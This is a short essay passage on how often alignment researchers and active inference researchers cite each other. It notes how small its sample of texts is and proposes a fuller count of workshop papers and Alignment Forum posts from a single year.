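A small check of citations in leading texts suggests that alignment researchers cite active inference work more often than the reverse. Critch cites the textbook by Parr, Pezzulo and Friston. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes cites both Friston and Millidge. Zarncke, whose program searches data for agents, cites a paper that Friston co-wrote. In the active inference literature, Beck and Ramstead's paper on moving Markov blankets cites no alignment work.

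Four texts are far too few to show how often each side cites the other. The three by alignment theorists all deal with Friston's subjects, so citations of him are to be expected. The single active inference paper is even weaker evidence, because if a third of such papers cited alignment theorists, one picked at random would still probably cite none. Reference lists also leave out what people learn in conversation, and Beck had met several alignment theorists in Austin.

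A fairer count would cover every paper from one year of the International Workshop on Active Inference and every Alignment Forum post on agency from the same year, and record how often each side cites the other. Whoever did the counting would also have to decide which side each writer belongs to. For example, Byrnes cited Millidge in 2023 as a proponent of the free-energy principle who accepted that it was a tautology, but by then Millidge was head of research at an alignment company.
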